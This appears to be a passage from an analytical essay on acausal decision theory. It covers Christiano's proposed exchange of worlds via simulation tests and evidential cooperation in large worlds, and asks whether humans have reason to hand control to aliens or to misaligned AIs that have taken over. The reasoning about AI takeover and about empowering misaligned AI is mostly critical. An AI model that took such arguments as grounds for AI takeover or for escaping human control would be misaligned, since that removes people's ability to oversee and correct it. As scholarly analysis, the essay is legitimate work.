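Christiano thought that followers of CDT should also find the exchange attractive. If civilizations test simulated aliens before releasing them, a civilization deciding whether to hand over its world may itself be a simulation undergoing this test, and Christiano saw little reason for it to assume otherwise. A real civilization would lose its home by handing over control, but a simulated one has no home to lose and gets released for trying to hand one over. The release would be an ordinary effect of its choice, because the simulators watch what it does and respond, so the argument doesn't depend on any correlation between distant minds.

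Neal's exception for near-perfect predictors in Newcomb's problem also relies on the idea that you may be a simulation, in this case one run by the predictor. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) contains the same idea. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, taking one box instead of both gains $1,000,000 or loses $1,000 with equal probability, an average gain of $499,500. Neal's simulated participant presumably ceases to exist soon after choosing, so this motivates her only if she cares about the real one. Christiano's simulated civilization gets the reward itself, so its members could be entirely selfish and still want to pass.

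### How likely would it have to be that we are inside?

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT should take one box if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation, because she has little to lose if she isn't. Handing over a world is a much bigger sacrifice. Let s be our credence that we are inside a test. Suppose, again using illustrative values that are not Christiano's, that release is worth 1, staying in the simulation is worth 0, and keeping a real home and gambling on AI is worth 0.9. Let v be how much we value what the aliens would do with our home if it is real.

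Handing over is worth s + (1 − s)v, and refusing is worth 0.9(1 − s). Handing over is therefore better when

s > (0.9 − v) / (1.9 − v).

| Worth to us of the alien successor (v) | Credence needed that we are inside (s) | Tests needed per outside civilization |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66% | 1.9 |
| 0 | 47% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 0.1 |

The last column gives the same condition as odds. There must be more than 0.9 − v tests for each civilization outside. The odds are more useful than the percentages because we might also be in a simulation that isn't a test. Suppose we were 98% sure we were in a historian's simulation where nothing we did would get us out, and divided the other 2% evenly between being tested and being outside. Handing over would still be slightly better at v = 0, since only the two smaller possibilities affect the choice.

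The threshold rises if failing the test is less bad. If simulators let rejected civilizations live on with an outcome worth 0.3, release gains those civilizations only 0.7, and the credence needed at v = 0 rises from 47% to 56%.

### Who would run the tests?

The best-known reason to think we might be simulated comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He calls a civilization posthuman once it has most of the technology that physics allows. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation. If a fraction f<sub>P</sub> of civilizations become posthuman, a fraction f<sub>I</sub> of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs N on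 average, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

f<sub>P</sub> f<sub>I</sub> N / (f<sub>P</sub> f<sub>I</sub> N + 1).

N could be very large. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second.

We can use the same formula for tests by counting only simulations that release people who would hand over their world. If 1% of civilizations become posthuman and 1% of those run tests, then at v = 0 each civilization that runs tests would have to run more than 9,000. Even at Bostrom's higher figure for the computation a simulation needs, his planet-sized computer could run that many in about a hundredth of a second, although rerunning evolution would take far longer.

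But a posthuman civilization has already survived the danger that the exchange is meant to avoid, so it has no need to swap worlds and must have some other motive for any tests it runs. The civilizations that still need the exchange are at about our stage and have far less computing power.

Suppose that a fraction n of those civilizations want to hand over their homes, that the same fraction of simulated civilizations would do so, and that the tests are perfect. Each tester needs 1/n attempts on average to find a civilization to release, so there are n × 1/n = 1 tests per outside civilization, whatever n is. If those are the only simulations, we have a 50% chance of being inside one, just above the 47% needed. Handing over is then worth 0.5 and refusing 0.45, the same ratio of 1 to 0.9 that followers of UDT find when they compare the two policies in advance.

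But if n is 0, there are no tests, and everyone can be sure they aren't in one. If n is one in a million, each tester needs a million attempts, and a civilization confined to one planet would probably run out of computing power long before it found anyone. So the argument works only if a fair number of civilizations have already accepted it or are handing over their worlds for some other reason.

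Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, find a similar problem more generally. They study agents who follow CDT but think someone else might be simulating them. Such an agent looks for a ratifiable policy, which is one that has the best causal effects assuming she will follow it. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, three policies are ratifiable: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy has the highest expected payoff of all possible policies, and the 36% policy has the lowest. All three are consistent with CDT, so an agent who follows CDT won't necessarily choose the best one. Similarly, if nobody tests and nobody hands over a world, followers of CDT have no reason to start, even if they would all be better off swapping.

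Cooper and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best in advance is always ratifiable if other parties' behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy and they randomize independently each time they act. They also show that if that dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable way of assigning beliefs about one's location can guarantee this. Christiano's scheme X, which releases people with a probability equal to the estimated chance that they would do the same, has no such jumps. A simulator who released only civilizations at least 95% likely to cooperate would introduce a jump.

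### From a count of tests to a credence

Even if we knew how many tests there were, we would need a rule for turning that number into a credence. Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If x% of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether experiences like yours are more or less likely to be simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be x%. He compares this to a harmless DNA sequence that x% of people carry. Until your DNA is sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be x%, even though the carriers all have different minds. He adds that if everyone bet according to the principle in a world where almost everyone was simulated, almost everyone would win.

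The principle is controversial. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes five readings of it and argues that two are false, two don't entail Bostrom's conclusion, and the fifth entails it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to believe. One argument for indifference is that if you can be certain whether you are simulated in some cases, you should be nearly certain in cases that are nearly the same. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that the certainty may be about which kinds of experience a simulation could have, and that your confidence in a claim like that needn't rise steadily with the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) goes further, holding that the number of copies of you doesn't matter and that you should expect whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from your present state.

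The DNA comparison is convincing when we know the size of each group, but we don't know whether simulators or tests exist at all. Bostrom stresses that his principle applies only to the question of which observer you are, and doesn't tell you to be indifferent between theories about what the world contains. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, similarly note that an AI could know all about the simulations people run and be unsure only whether it was in one, whereas if we learned that we were simulated, it would change our whole picture of the world and we would still have to ask who was simulating us and why.

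Two common rules give very different answers when we don't know whether testers exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they exist, and that if they do, they run 100 tests for each civilization outside the tests.

- "Halfing" keeps the chance that testers exist at 10%, because you would have found yourself facing this choice either way. Your credence that you are inside is then 9.9%.
- "Thirding" gives more weight to worlds with more people in your position. There are 10 expected tests for each outside civilization, so your credence is 10/11, or 91%.

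(The names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and doesn't know which waking it is.) In Newcomb's problem, this disagreement hardly matters, since either answer is far above 0.1%. Here it determines whether you should favour keeping our world or giving it away. If you favour halfing, your credence that you are being tested can't exceed your credence that testers exist, no matter how many tests they would run. *AI creation and the cosmic host* illustrates this limit with a case where a fair coin decides whether a simulator arises. Even if the simulator would run vast numbers of simulations, the chance that we are in one is only about 50% on this view.

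### Would our choice get us released?

Even if we are inside a test, our choice has to cause our release, and the simulators may misread our intentions. As before, wrongly rejecting some cooperators does no harm on average, but wrongly passing selfish civilizations does. If n is 10% and the test passes 5% of selfish civilizations, the simulators find someone to release sooner, so they run only 0.69 tests per outside civilization. Our chance of being inside a test then falls to 41%, and we might be released even if we refused to cooperate. At v = 0, the causal argument works only if the test wrongly passes fewer than about 1.1% of selfish civilizations.

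A civilization might also prepare for the handover and then back out. Followers of CDT have a particular reason to do this, because if nobody has released them by the last step, they are probably outside the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues describe a similar failure in which two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it for real. If the simulated agents don't get to watch a simulation of their own, the real ones can tell that they are real, and both defect. Cooperation becomes possible if no agent can tell from what it sees whether it is real. This is the case when the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a small chance at each level that the device doesn't run another.

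If simulators run the fake handover to its end before releasing anyone, a follower of CDT has no safe moment to back out. It isn't clear how well they could do this. Kovarik and colleagues think simulations plausibly become much harder to disguise when agents interact more with the outside world. Bostrom is more optimistic, at least about posthuman simulators, because they could fill in details only when someone looked, and could edit the memories of anyone who noticed an anomaly or rewind the simulation a few seconds. After its release, a civilization could still break any promises it had made to the people who gave up their home. That wouldn't make release less attractive, but it would lower v for those outside.

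Simulators might instead reward something else. Suppose that for each outside civilization, one test rewards handing over control and 0.2 tests reward keeping it, perhaps because some simulators want a successor careful enough to align its own AI. That leaves a net 0.8 tests in favor of handing over control, which is too few at v = 0. Christiano could reply that civilizations in the exchange have a definite reason to reward generosity, since they gain only if their partners are generous too. This is a good reply where the exchange already exists, but a civilization that has given up on aligning its own AI also has an obvious reason to release a civilization that succeeded.

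The causal argument also depends on what kind of AI we would hand our world to. Simulators in the exchange want partners that check whom they release, so they might well reject humans for releasing a neural network whose intentions nobody could check. The argument therefore gives humans little reason to release the kind of AI they are building.

Even in the right kind of test, an individual's deliberation might not count for much, depending on whom the simulators include. Christiano's less computationally demanding kind of test might simulate only 100,000 people. With about 8 billion people outside and one such test, each of us would have only about 1 chance in 80,000 of being inside, but each person inside would have roughly 80,000 times as much influence on the result as a person outside has on what humanity does. These two effects roughly cancel if the simulators choose a representative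 sample, but not if they include only heads of government and the people who run AI companies. Anyone who knew she would be left out could affect only a real handover, and would have no causal reason to support one unless v was above 0.9.

### What happens if we find out where we are?

The causal and acausal versions of the argument would give different results if we discovered that we were outside any simulation. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. If you know you are the twin in red shoes, you can't think you might be the one in blue, so under CDT you should defect even though your twin still reasons exactly as you do. Similarly, if physicists somehow proved that our universe was not a simulation, a follower of CDT would lose all of Christiano's reason to hand over the world, while a follower of UDT would keep it because she chooses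 the policy that looked best before she knew where she was.

Christiano's causal version avoids acausal reasoning, but it relies instead on a premise about how likely we are to be in a test, which is at least as contestable. At v = 0, we would need to think that tests are almost as common as real civilizations like ours, and we have no evidence that anyone has ever run one. At v = 0.8, we would need only a 9% credence that we are in a test, but most of the case for handing over the world would then come from what the aliens would do with it.

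## How could helping an AI's values be evidence that distant AIs help ours?

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), our decision to help the values of distant agents is evidence that they have decided to help ours, if they reason about such choices the way we do. Nobody has to check on anybody, so ECL doesn't require what Christiano's exchange does, which is civilizations that run simulations, test the people inside and let some of them out. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) sets out the idea at length. Few people work on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research, but ECL is not currently a research priority even there, according to the group's *Overview* of the subject.

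Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems each get a letter asking them to reply with C or D, without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and sending D adds $5 to your own. Each person gets $5 if everyone sends D and $38 if everyone sends C. Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by sending D, so a follower of CDT sends D.

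A follower of EDT also considers what her reply suggests about the other 19. Suppose her sending C is evidence that raises the probability of each of them sending C by k. Sending C then adds 19 × $2 × k, or $38k, to her expected payoff and costs her $5, so she should send it when k is above about 13%. With only one other player, she could gain at most $2, so sending C would never be worth the $5. More players can therefore make up for a weaker correlation, and a very large universe might contain a great many.

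The reasoning in the letter example also applies to values instead of bank balances. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left in your part of the universe. You could reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 by your values. Or you could use the same resources to create a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 by the values of some agents elsewhere. One of those agents lives in a world where most of the interesting things already exist, but where there are still wars and blood sports that she could end using few of her resources. If she reasons as you do, your decision to create the society is evidence that she will end the wars and blood sports.

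The agent you help can be different from the one who helps you. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C helps A. Oesterheld concludes that we should help cooperators who could never help us, because our decisions may also correlate with those of agents who can.

### What the argument assumes

ECL relies on six premises.

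1. The universe is very large. It has to contain a great many agents who think about these choices roughly as we do. An ordinary space that goes on forever would be enough, as would the many branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.
2. We should choose by an acausal decision theory. EDT supports ECL directly, and LDT may do so if distant agents count as running the same decision procedure. The standard version of CDT gives it no support.
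3. Agents with different values make correlated choices. A near-copy who wants exactly what you want is no use as a trading partner, because she would already be doing what you'd like. ECL needs agents who share our reasoning but have other goals. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that there is enough correlation of this kind, and whether it extends to AIs is a question in its own right.
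4. There are gains from trade. Each side has to be able to do more for the other's values than it gives up of its own.
5. Agents know something about what others want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about this, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. Neither tells us much about an AI whose goals come from a training process that went wrong.
6. Both sides have universe-wide values. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, defines these by asking what you would care about if your choices had a large enough impact on places beyond your reach. If that impact would dominate your decision, your values are universe-wide.

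The last premise doesn't hold for many people. Someone who cares only about people on Earth would have to give something up here under ECL, and she would place no value on its direct benefit, which is that human values are served elsewhere. ECL could help her indirectly if distant agents cared about young civilizations and an AI on Earth spared us for those agents' sake, but that requires a separate argument about what those agents want.

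Most people probably have a mixture of universe-wide and more local values. Finnveden also thinks this view is more realistic, and his advice is about how to act on the universe-wide values. Because of those values, someone might favour a small sacrifice for distant agents even if she would never risk her family's lives for them.

### Which AI is the partner?

Under ECL, the values of the AI we build matter because distant AIs may share them, and those AIs may be deciding whether to do something for values like ours. The AI we build has no obligation under ECL to treat us well in return for our treating it well.

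Suppose, returning to the pi-calculator example, that many distant AIs want digits of pi computed and don't care where. If we let our AI compute them, those distant AIs get something they want. Our choice to allow this is some evidence that they will use part of their own resources for things humans value. The trade is unaffected if the AI on Earth follows CDT, has no interest in cooperation and never thinks about humans again.

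Suppose our AI is kind and grateful, but its values are so peculiar that no other agent shares them. It may do us a lot of good, but ECL gives us no reason to empower it. The same is true if distant AIs share its goal but each cares only about its own planet, or if they have never heard of acausal cooperation and wouldn't act on it.

The distant partners could also be evolved aliens, or AIs that successfully carry out the aliens' wishes. Such AIs count as aligned however strange the aliens are. Finnveden treats aliens and misaligned AIs separately because aliens' minds, and the decisions they face, are probably more like ours. But AIs may control a large share of what there is to trade. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to create AI more intelligent than themselves, since evolved minds aren't well suited to frequent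 maintenance or improvement.

### How strong does the correlation have to be?

With a single partner, cooperation is worthwhile when the correlation (k) times the benefit (b) exceeds the loss from helping (c), or k × b > c. In a large universe, your choice is also evidence about agents who share your values. If you help, more of them probably help too, and each one that does adds another loss of c by your values.

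As an illustration, suppose N agents share our values and N others share the values of some AI. Each can perform an act that costs its own values c and gives the other side's values b. If we help, each agent with our values is k<sub>same</sub> likelier to help, and each agent with the AI's values is k<sub>other</sub> likelier. When N is large enough for us to ignore the cost of our own single act, helping pays if

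k<sub>other</sub> / k<sub>same</sub> > c / b.

If helping gives three times what it takes, the ratio of k<sub>other</sub> to k<sub>same</sub> has to be more than one third for our values to gain. For example, if N is a million, c is 1, b is 3 and k<sub>same</sub> is 1%, our values lose 10,001 from helping, counting our own act. They gain 12,000 if k<sub>other</sub> is 0.4%, but only 9,000 if it is 0.3%. Making both correlations ten times stronger or weaker wouldn't change which choice is better.

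The argument therefore depends on whether our choice is evidence about agents with the AI's values to nearly the same degree as it is about agents with our own. Being evidence about somebody in a large universe isn't enough, because a larger universe multiplies the losses along with the benefits.

The condition is very demanding if the act is handing over the world. In the exchange of worlds, keeping our home and gambling on AI was worth 0.9, so we would lose 0.9 by giving it up to an AI that does nothing we value. If a distant AI gave human values a whole home in return, we would gain 1, so the ratio would have to exceed 90%. The trade would be even less attractive to the AIs. Each would give up a secure home worth 1 to its values for another home worth 1, which is worthwhile only if the AI correlates more with us than with AIs that share its values.

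ECL is therefore a much better argument for favours that require little sacrifice than for surrendering the planet. If an act gives the other side a hundred times what we give up, a ratio of only 1% is enough.

### A formal model of the bargain

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the players never meet. Each of the n players is in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of its values and its situation, including what it can do. Each player knows its own type but has only beliefs about the others' types.

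Treutlein assumes that a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every player. This is suitable for someone who cares about total welfare, but not for someone who cares about average welfare across all the universes. He also assumes that only a player's type matters, and not which universe it lives in. The expected utility of a player of type t is then

u<sub>t,t</sub> + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u<sub>t′,t</sub>.

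Here u<sub>t′,t</sub> is what a player of type t′ contributes to the values of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player having type t′, and the sum runs over all types. The term before the plus sign is what the player achieves for itself at home, and it hardly matters when n is very large.

A compromise therefore benefits type t if t gains more from other types joining in than it loses from its own type joining in, with each weighted by how common t believes those players are. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also account for doubts about whether other players reason similarly enough. With two types, the probabilities have the same role as the two correlations above. If helping gives the recipient three times what the helper loses, a type gains when it puts more than 25% of the weight on the other type, since at 25% the weighted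 gain (3 × 25%) equals the weighted loss (1 × 75%).

Real agents can also decide how much to help. Treutlein examines two types of agent that divide resources between their own values and the other's, with diminishing returns to spending on either. As the weight on the other type falls, each side gives less and also puts less weight on what it receives. Following Stuart Armstrong, he calls this a "double decrease". The table gives illustrative figures for a symmetrical case. Each side has one unit of resources to divide, and spending x units on a set of values is worth either √x or ln(1 + 100x) according to those values.

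| Weight on the other type | Share given (√x) | Gain over no trade (√x) | Share given (logarithm) | Gain over no trade (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% | 3.5% |

With square-root returns, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the weight, so almost nothing is left at 10%. With logarithmic returns, where extra resources lose their value sooner, the gain falls more slowly as the weight shrinks. If both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last and are equally good at serving either set of values, they gain nothing from trade at any of these weights. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might well value galaxies that way, since there is always another digit to compute.

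The players also have to settle on one compromise without negotiating. Treutlein shows that all the players who cooperate must maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one without harming another. But they have to choose the weights separately. Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utility function to a common measure and adding up the results. Treutlein objects that this can leave some players worse off than they would be with no deal, so they would have no reason to take part.

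Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution. You consider only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be with no deal, multiply together each side's gain over no deal, and choose the outcome with the largest product. He thinks this could serve as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Each player also needs a reason to do its part. In the usual kind of equilibrium, each player takes the others' behaviour as given and pursues its own values at home. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each action a player might take is the best one given what taking it would reveal about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for some players and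 harms none is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies when the ordinary equilibrium is the no-deal outcome.

That theorem shows that cooperation is consistent if agents have suitably correlated beliefs, but it doesn't show that any agents have such beliefs. It also applies to very lopsided deals, so the players can't use it to choose between deals.

Some groups might do better by leaving others out. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a game in which two players can each press a button that takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player and gives $3 to the other presser. If both press, they each gain $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player has a button that costs her $1 and gives each of the others $1, and everyone can transfer money. If all three press, the first two gain $3 each and she loses $3, for a total gain of $3. To keep her from losing,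 the first two would have to pay her $3 between them, leaving themselves $1.50 each, which is less than the $2 they each gain without her.

Humans could be in the third player's position. Distant AIs might correlate strongly with each other and weakly with us, and agree on projects that harm what we value. Treutlein finds that if those left out of a deal go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no deal that is both better than everyone doing that and stable, meaning that no group would want to leave. A stable deal always exists if any group considering leaving expects the others to choose, from the sensible ways to serve their own values, the one that is worst for the group. It isn't obvious which assumption fits agents who never communicate.

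### Can humans trade with AIs that come later?

Humans and AIs face different choices. Humans today can influence what the first powerful AIs are like, but they don't control any galaxies and know very little about what distant agents want. An AI that has taken over may be able to give away galaxies, but it can no longer affect how its makers built it. Finnveden expects future actors to be better placed for ECL than we are, because they will know more about which values exist elsewhere and will decide directly what to do with the universe.

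If the two sides can't perform the same act, it's unclear what our act would be evidence of. Finnveden solves this by making the choice more abstract. We could decide to follow a procedure for finding a joint plan that shares the gains fairly and that everyone who follows the procedure expects to benefit from. A distant AI could decide to follow the same procedure, even though the plan gives it a completely different task.

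He illustrates this with Alice, who can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob, who can send Alice any amount. Each chooses without seeing what the other does, and each thinks that taking part makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to take part. If the plan is for Bob to send $2.33, both expect to gain about $0.17, which seems fair if fairness means equal gains in dollars. The Nash bargaining solution would have Bob send $2.25, so Alice would expect to gain about $0.13 and Bob $0.25. The difference is small here, but it shows how two reasonable agents could choose different plans when they can't discuss them.

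For a large universe, Finnveden replaces Alice with a great many agents who want only paperclips and Bob with a great many who want only staples. Each clipper can make six staples for the cost of one paperclip, while a stapler has to give up one staple for each paperclip. Each agent's choice raises the probability that others with the same values take part by 20 percentage points, and that others with different values do so by 10. Call the clippers A and the staplers B, and let k<sub>AB</sub> be how much a clipper's choice is evidence about a stapler's. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal is possible when

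(k<sub>AB</sub> / k<sub>AA</sub>) × (k<sub>BA</sub> / k<sub>BB</sub>) × (b<sub>A</sub> / c<sub>A</sub>) × (b<sub>B</sub> / c<sub>B</sub>) > 1,

where c is what each side gives up and b is what the other side gains from it. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so there is room for a deal. For each paperclip that a clipper gives up, each stapler has to make between two and three.

The condition doesn't depend on the number of agents on each side. If there were twice as many clippers, each stapler would have to make between four and six paperclips instead, but a deal would still be possible. Differences in resources don't necessarily prevent trade either, since the side with more can give more.

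An exchange between humans and AIs can therefore work even if their powers are very different, but it may still fail if choices are less correlated between the two groups than within each. Suppose our choice is half as much evidence about distant AIs as about agents with our values, while an AI's choice is only a twentieth as much evidence about us as about its own kind. The product of these ratios is 0.025, so for the exchange to work, the product of what each side can do for the other per unit of what it gives up would have to exceed 40.

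The AI's ratio could easily be the smaller one. Finnveden points out that a follower of EDT can influence only what she hasn't yet learned. If a powerful AI has already worked out what civilizations at our stage usually do, its own choice tells it little more about us. A human might conclude that her choice is better evidence about AIs than about people, because she thinks most AIs follow EDT and few humans do. But if that's true, those AIs would have little reason to think their choices were evidence about humans.

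The calculation also assumes that both sides know all these numbers. Finnveden notes that agents who treat their own existence as evidence may each conclude that their own kind is more common than it is. If the clippers and the staplers each believed that they outnumbered the other side two to one, the clippers would want at least four paperclips from each stapler, and the staplers would offer at most one and a half. They would make no deal, even though they could make one if they agreed about the numbers.

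### What could help an AI whose values nobody knows?

We could help distant AIs most directly by letting an AI that shares their values take over here, but this would also sacrifice the most of what humans value. Finnveden suggests that we might instead build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned despite our efforts, it is more likely to succeed at pursuing values that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. If this change affected only futures where alignment had already failed, it would sacrifice very little of what humans value, so even a weak correlation with distant AIs might justify it.

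But we don't know which changes those distant AIs would welcome. If they mostly want some simple physical pattern, pushing our AI toward more complicated goals would make things worse for them. Making the AI better at achieving its goals might please them if they share those goals, but it could also make the AI more dangerous to people here, and then the change would no longer be a small sacrifice for us. Finnveden thinks it is very difficult to tell which changes would help and which would harm.

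Another option is to make AIs more willing to look for deals with agents whose values differ from theirs. Forethought's *Project Ideas* describes an interaction as better if it leaves the other actors better off by their own standards, particularly when this doesn't put the AI at much of a disadvantage. We wouldn't have to know what the other actors want, because the AI could find out later or leave them room to pursue it themselves. Finnveden also makes modest guesses about aliens, namely that they probably prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to ones prone to conflict. These guesses seem nearly as safe for AIs that want to use resources across the universe.

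This kind of help would also benefit evolved aliens, whose choices may correlate with ours more than AIs' choices do, so it could be worthwhile even if our choices are no evidence of what AIs do. The more specific proposals, which favour a particular AI's values, work only if our choices correlate at least somewhat with those of distant AIs.

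## Are humans and AIs similar enough for one's choice to be evidence of the other's?

A human and a misaligned AI want different things, so ECL gives them a reason to help each other only if one's choice is still evidence of the other's. Nobody has measured how strong that evidence is. The few people who have written about it offer rough guesses, and some think the correlation between the choices of agents with different values is too weak to act on.

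### The same argument for every set of values

The main reason to expect a link between their choices is that the argument for ECL makes little reference to what anyone wants. Finnveden points out that people who mainly want to fill the far future with good things and people who mainly want to prevent suffering have thought about ECL in similar ways. Suppose someone who wants a flourishing future works through the argument and drops a project that would help her cause a little but set back the prevention of suffering a lot. She would have reasoned the same way if the two causes were swapped, so her decision should be about as much evidence about distant people who want to prevent suffering as about distant people who share her goal.

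An AI that wants digits of pi could follow the same steps with pi in place of flourishing. Oesterheld's 2017 paper on ECL allows for such partners because it treats rationality and values as largely independent, so an agent with almost any goal could reason well about cooperation.

That independence may not help much, because even if any goal can be combined with any way of reasoning, the combinations that actually occur may be far from random. Someone willing to change her plans because of an argument about aliens is probably also unusually impartial and inclined to add up harms and benefits. If so, people who reason like her will tend to share some of her values.

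Jim Buhler raises this point against Oesterheld's paper in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He thinks it implicitly assumes that the agents whose decisions are linked with yours have roughly the same mix of values as everyone in the universe who is willing to cooperate acausally. That assumption holds only if what links two agents' decisions has little to do with what gave them their values, and Buhler sees no reason to believe that.

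### What your own choice adds

Finnveden gives a different argument against a strong link. Most of what you know about how people respond to ECL comes from watching others, so your own decision may be little new evidence about people in general. It may be stronger evidence about people who are especially similar to you and in especially similar situations, and sharing your values could be part of that similarity.

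A standard piece of probability theory shows how fast the evidence runs out. Suppose you start with no idea what fraction of agents accept the argument, and treat every fraction as equally likely. If you accept it, you should put the chance that the next agent accepts at 2/3, and if you reject it, at 1/3. The gap between those two chances is the correlation k, here 33%. Once you have already seen n other agents decide, the gap shrinks to

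k = 1 / (n + 3).

After you have seen 97 other people decide, your own decision shifts your estimate by only one percentage point. But the formula treats all agents as interchangeable. You may have seen many people respond to the argument but nobody who thinks quite like you, in which case your decision would still be evidence about agents who think like you.

Your choice is excellent evidence about what exact copies of you choose, but Finnveden doesn't think they account for most of your influence, because weak evidence about a much larger number of agents counts for more. It matters whether some fairly broad class of agents resembles you in the ways that affect this decision, and whether your values (or something that usually comes with them) help determine who is in it.

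### At least 10%

Finnveden says he is quite uncertain, but after accounting for that uncertainty, he feels that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about the first group's values as about his own.

That guess requires only modest assumptions. Suppose you give a 10% chance that values make no difference to the link, and a 90% chance that your choice is no evidence at all about people with other values. If your choice is equally good evidence about people with your own values in both cases, then on average it is 10% as strong as evidence about people with other values. To get well below that, you have to be confident that the argument from similar reasoning fails almost completely. But the guess is about humans, who share a biology with the people they disagree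 with, and often a language and much of what they have read.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tries a figure of one third for evolved aliens, mainly to show how a calculation would go. He says he is "pretty clueless" about the figure. He is considering the choice between making AI slightly better aligned with our own values and making it slightly more cooperative with distant civilizations, whatever they value.

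In his model, each distant civilization i has a number v(i) between 0 and 1 for how far its values overlap with ours, and a number c(i) for how likely our choice is to carry over to it. Let f be the average overlap. Without ECL, we should value a benefit to a random civilization f times as much as the same benefit to ourselves. With ECL, each choice brings a crowd of similar choices with it. If we favour ourselves by x units, a civilization that follows suit favours itself by x units, which is worth x × v(i) to us. If we help a random civilization by one unit, a civilization that follows suit does the same, which is worth f to us. We should therefore help others unless

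x > f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i).

Now let r be how much our choice tells us about civilizations that don't share our values, as a fraction of what it tells us about those that do. The right-hand side then becomes

f + (1 − f) × r.

We care about the f part anyway, and ECL adds the rest. Finnveden estimates that f is about 18% for evolved civilizations with universe-wide values. He averages over a one-third chance that his own values are simple and fairly common and a two-thirds chance that they are complicated and rare. The table combines his f with several values of r, but only r = 1/3 is his.

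| Evidence about those with other values, relative to those with ours (r) | Weight on a random civilization's values | Increase due to ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.6 times |
| 33% | 45% | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 26% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 19% | 1.05 times |

Finnveden calls his numbers terrible and suspects that more thought would lead him to an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times. He also finds it a bit shaky to assume that other civilizations face a comparable choice.

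For an AI whose values have nothing in common with ours, f approaches zero and the weight we should put on its values approaches r. We would have some reason to help aliens who share some of our values even if our decisions weren't linked to theirs. But if an AI only wants to calculate digits of pi, the link between our decisions is our whole reason to help it through ECL. If that link is 1% as strong as our link to agents with our values, we should care 1% as much about digits of pi as about what we want ourselves.

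A reader of Finnveden's post objected to one of the sources he cites for the strength of the correlation, Treutlein's wager in favour of acting as though your decisions correlate with those of agents who aren't exact copies of you. Such agents could still share your values, so the wager may increase the number of agents you treat as correlated with you without adding any who want something different. Buhler allows that the gains might be large even if only a tiny proportion of agents have different values, provided the total number of agents is enormous. But in the last section's simple model, a bigger universe also multiplies what our own side gives up, so it doesn't make the trade worthwhile.

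### Why expect less from AIs?

Finnveden expects our choices to be weaker evidence of what misaligned AIs will choose than of what aliens will choose, because AIs' minds and decisions probably differ more from ours. An evolved species close to building powerful AI has to decide, as we do, how careful to be and whose interests to consider while its own survival is in doubt, whereas an AI that has already taken control is deciding what to do with its galaxies. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own, and he thinks it possible that we aren't similar enough to AIs for the argument to work at all.

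In a footnote, he says he might decide on reflection that cooperating with misaligned AIs is as reasonable as cooperating with evolved civilizations that haven't yet built powerful AI. This would make only a modest difference to the choice in his model. He doesn't expect AI-controlled civilizations to be much more numerous than those with evolved values, so including them as partners would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations in general. The question matters much more for proposals that favour AIs specifically, because ECL doesn't support those proposals if human choices aren't evidence of AIs' choices.

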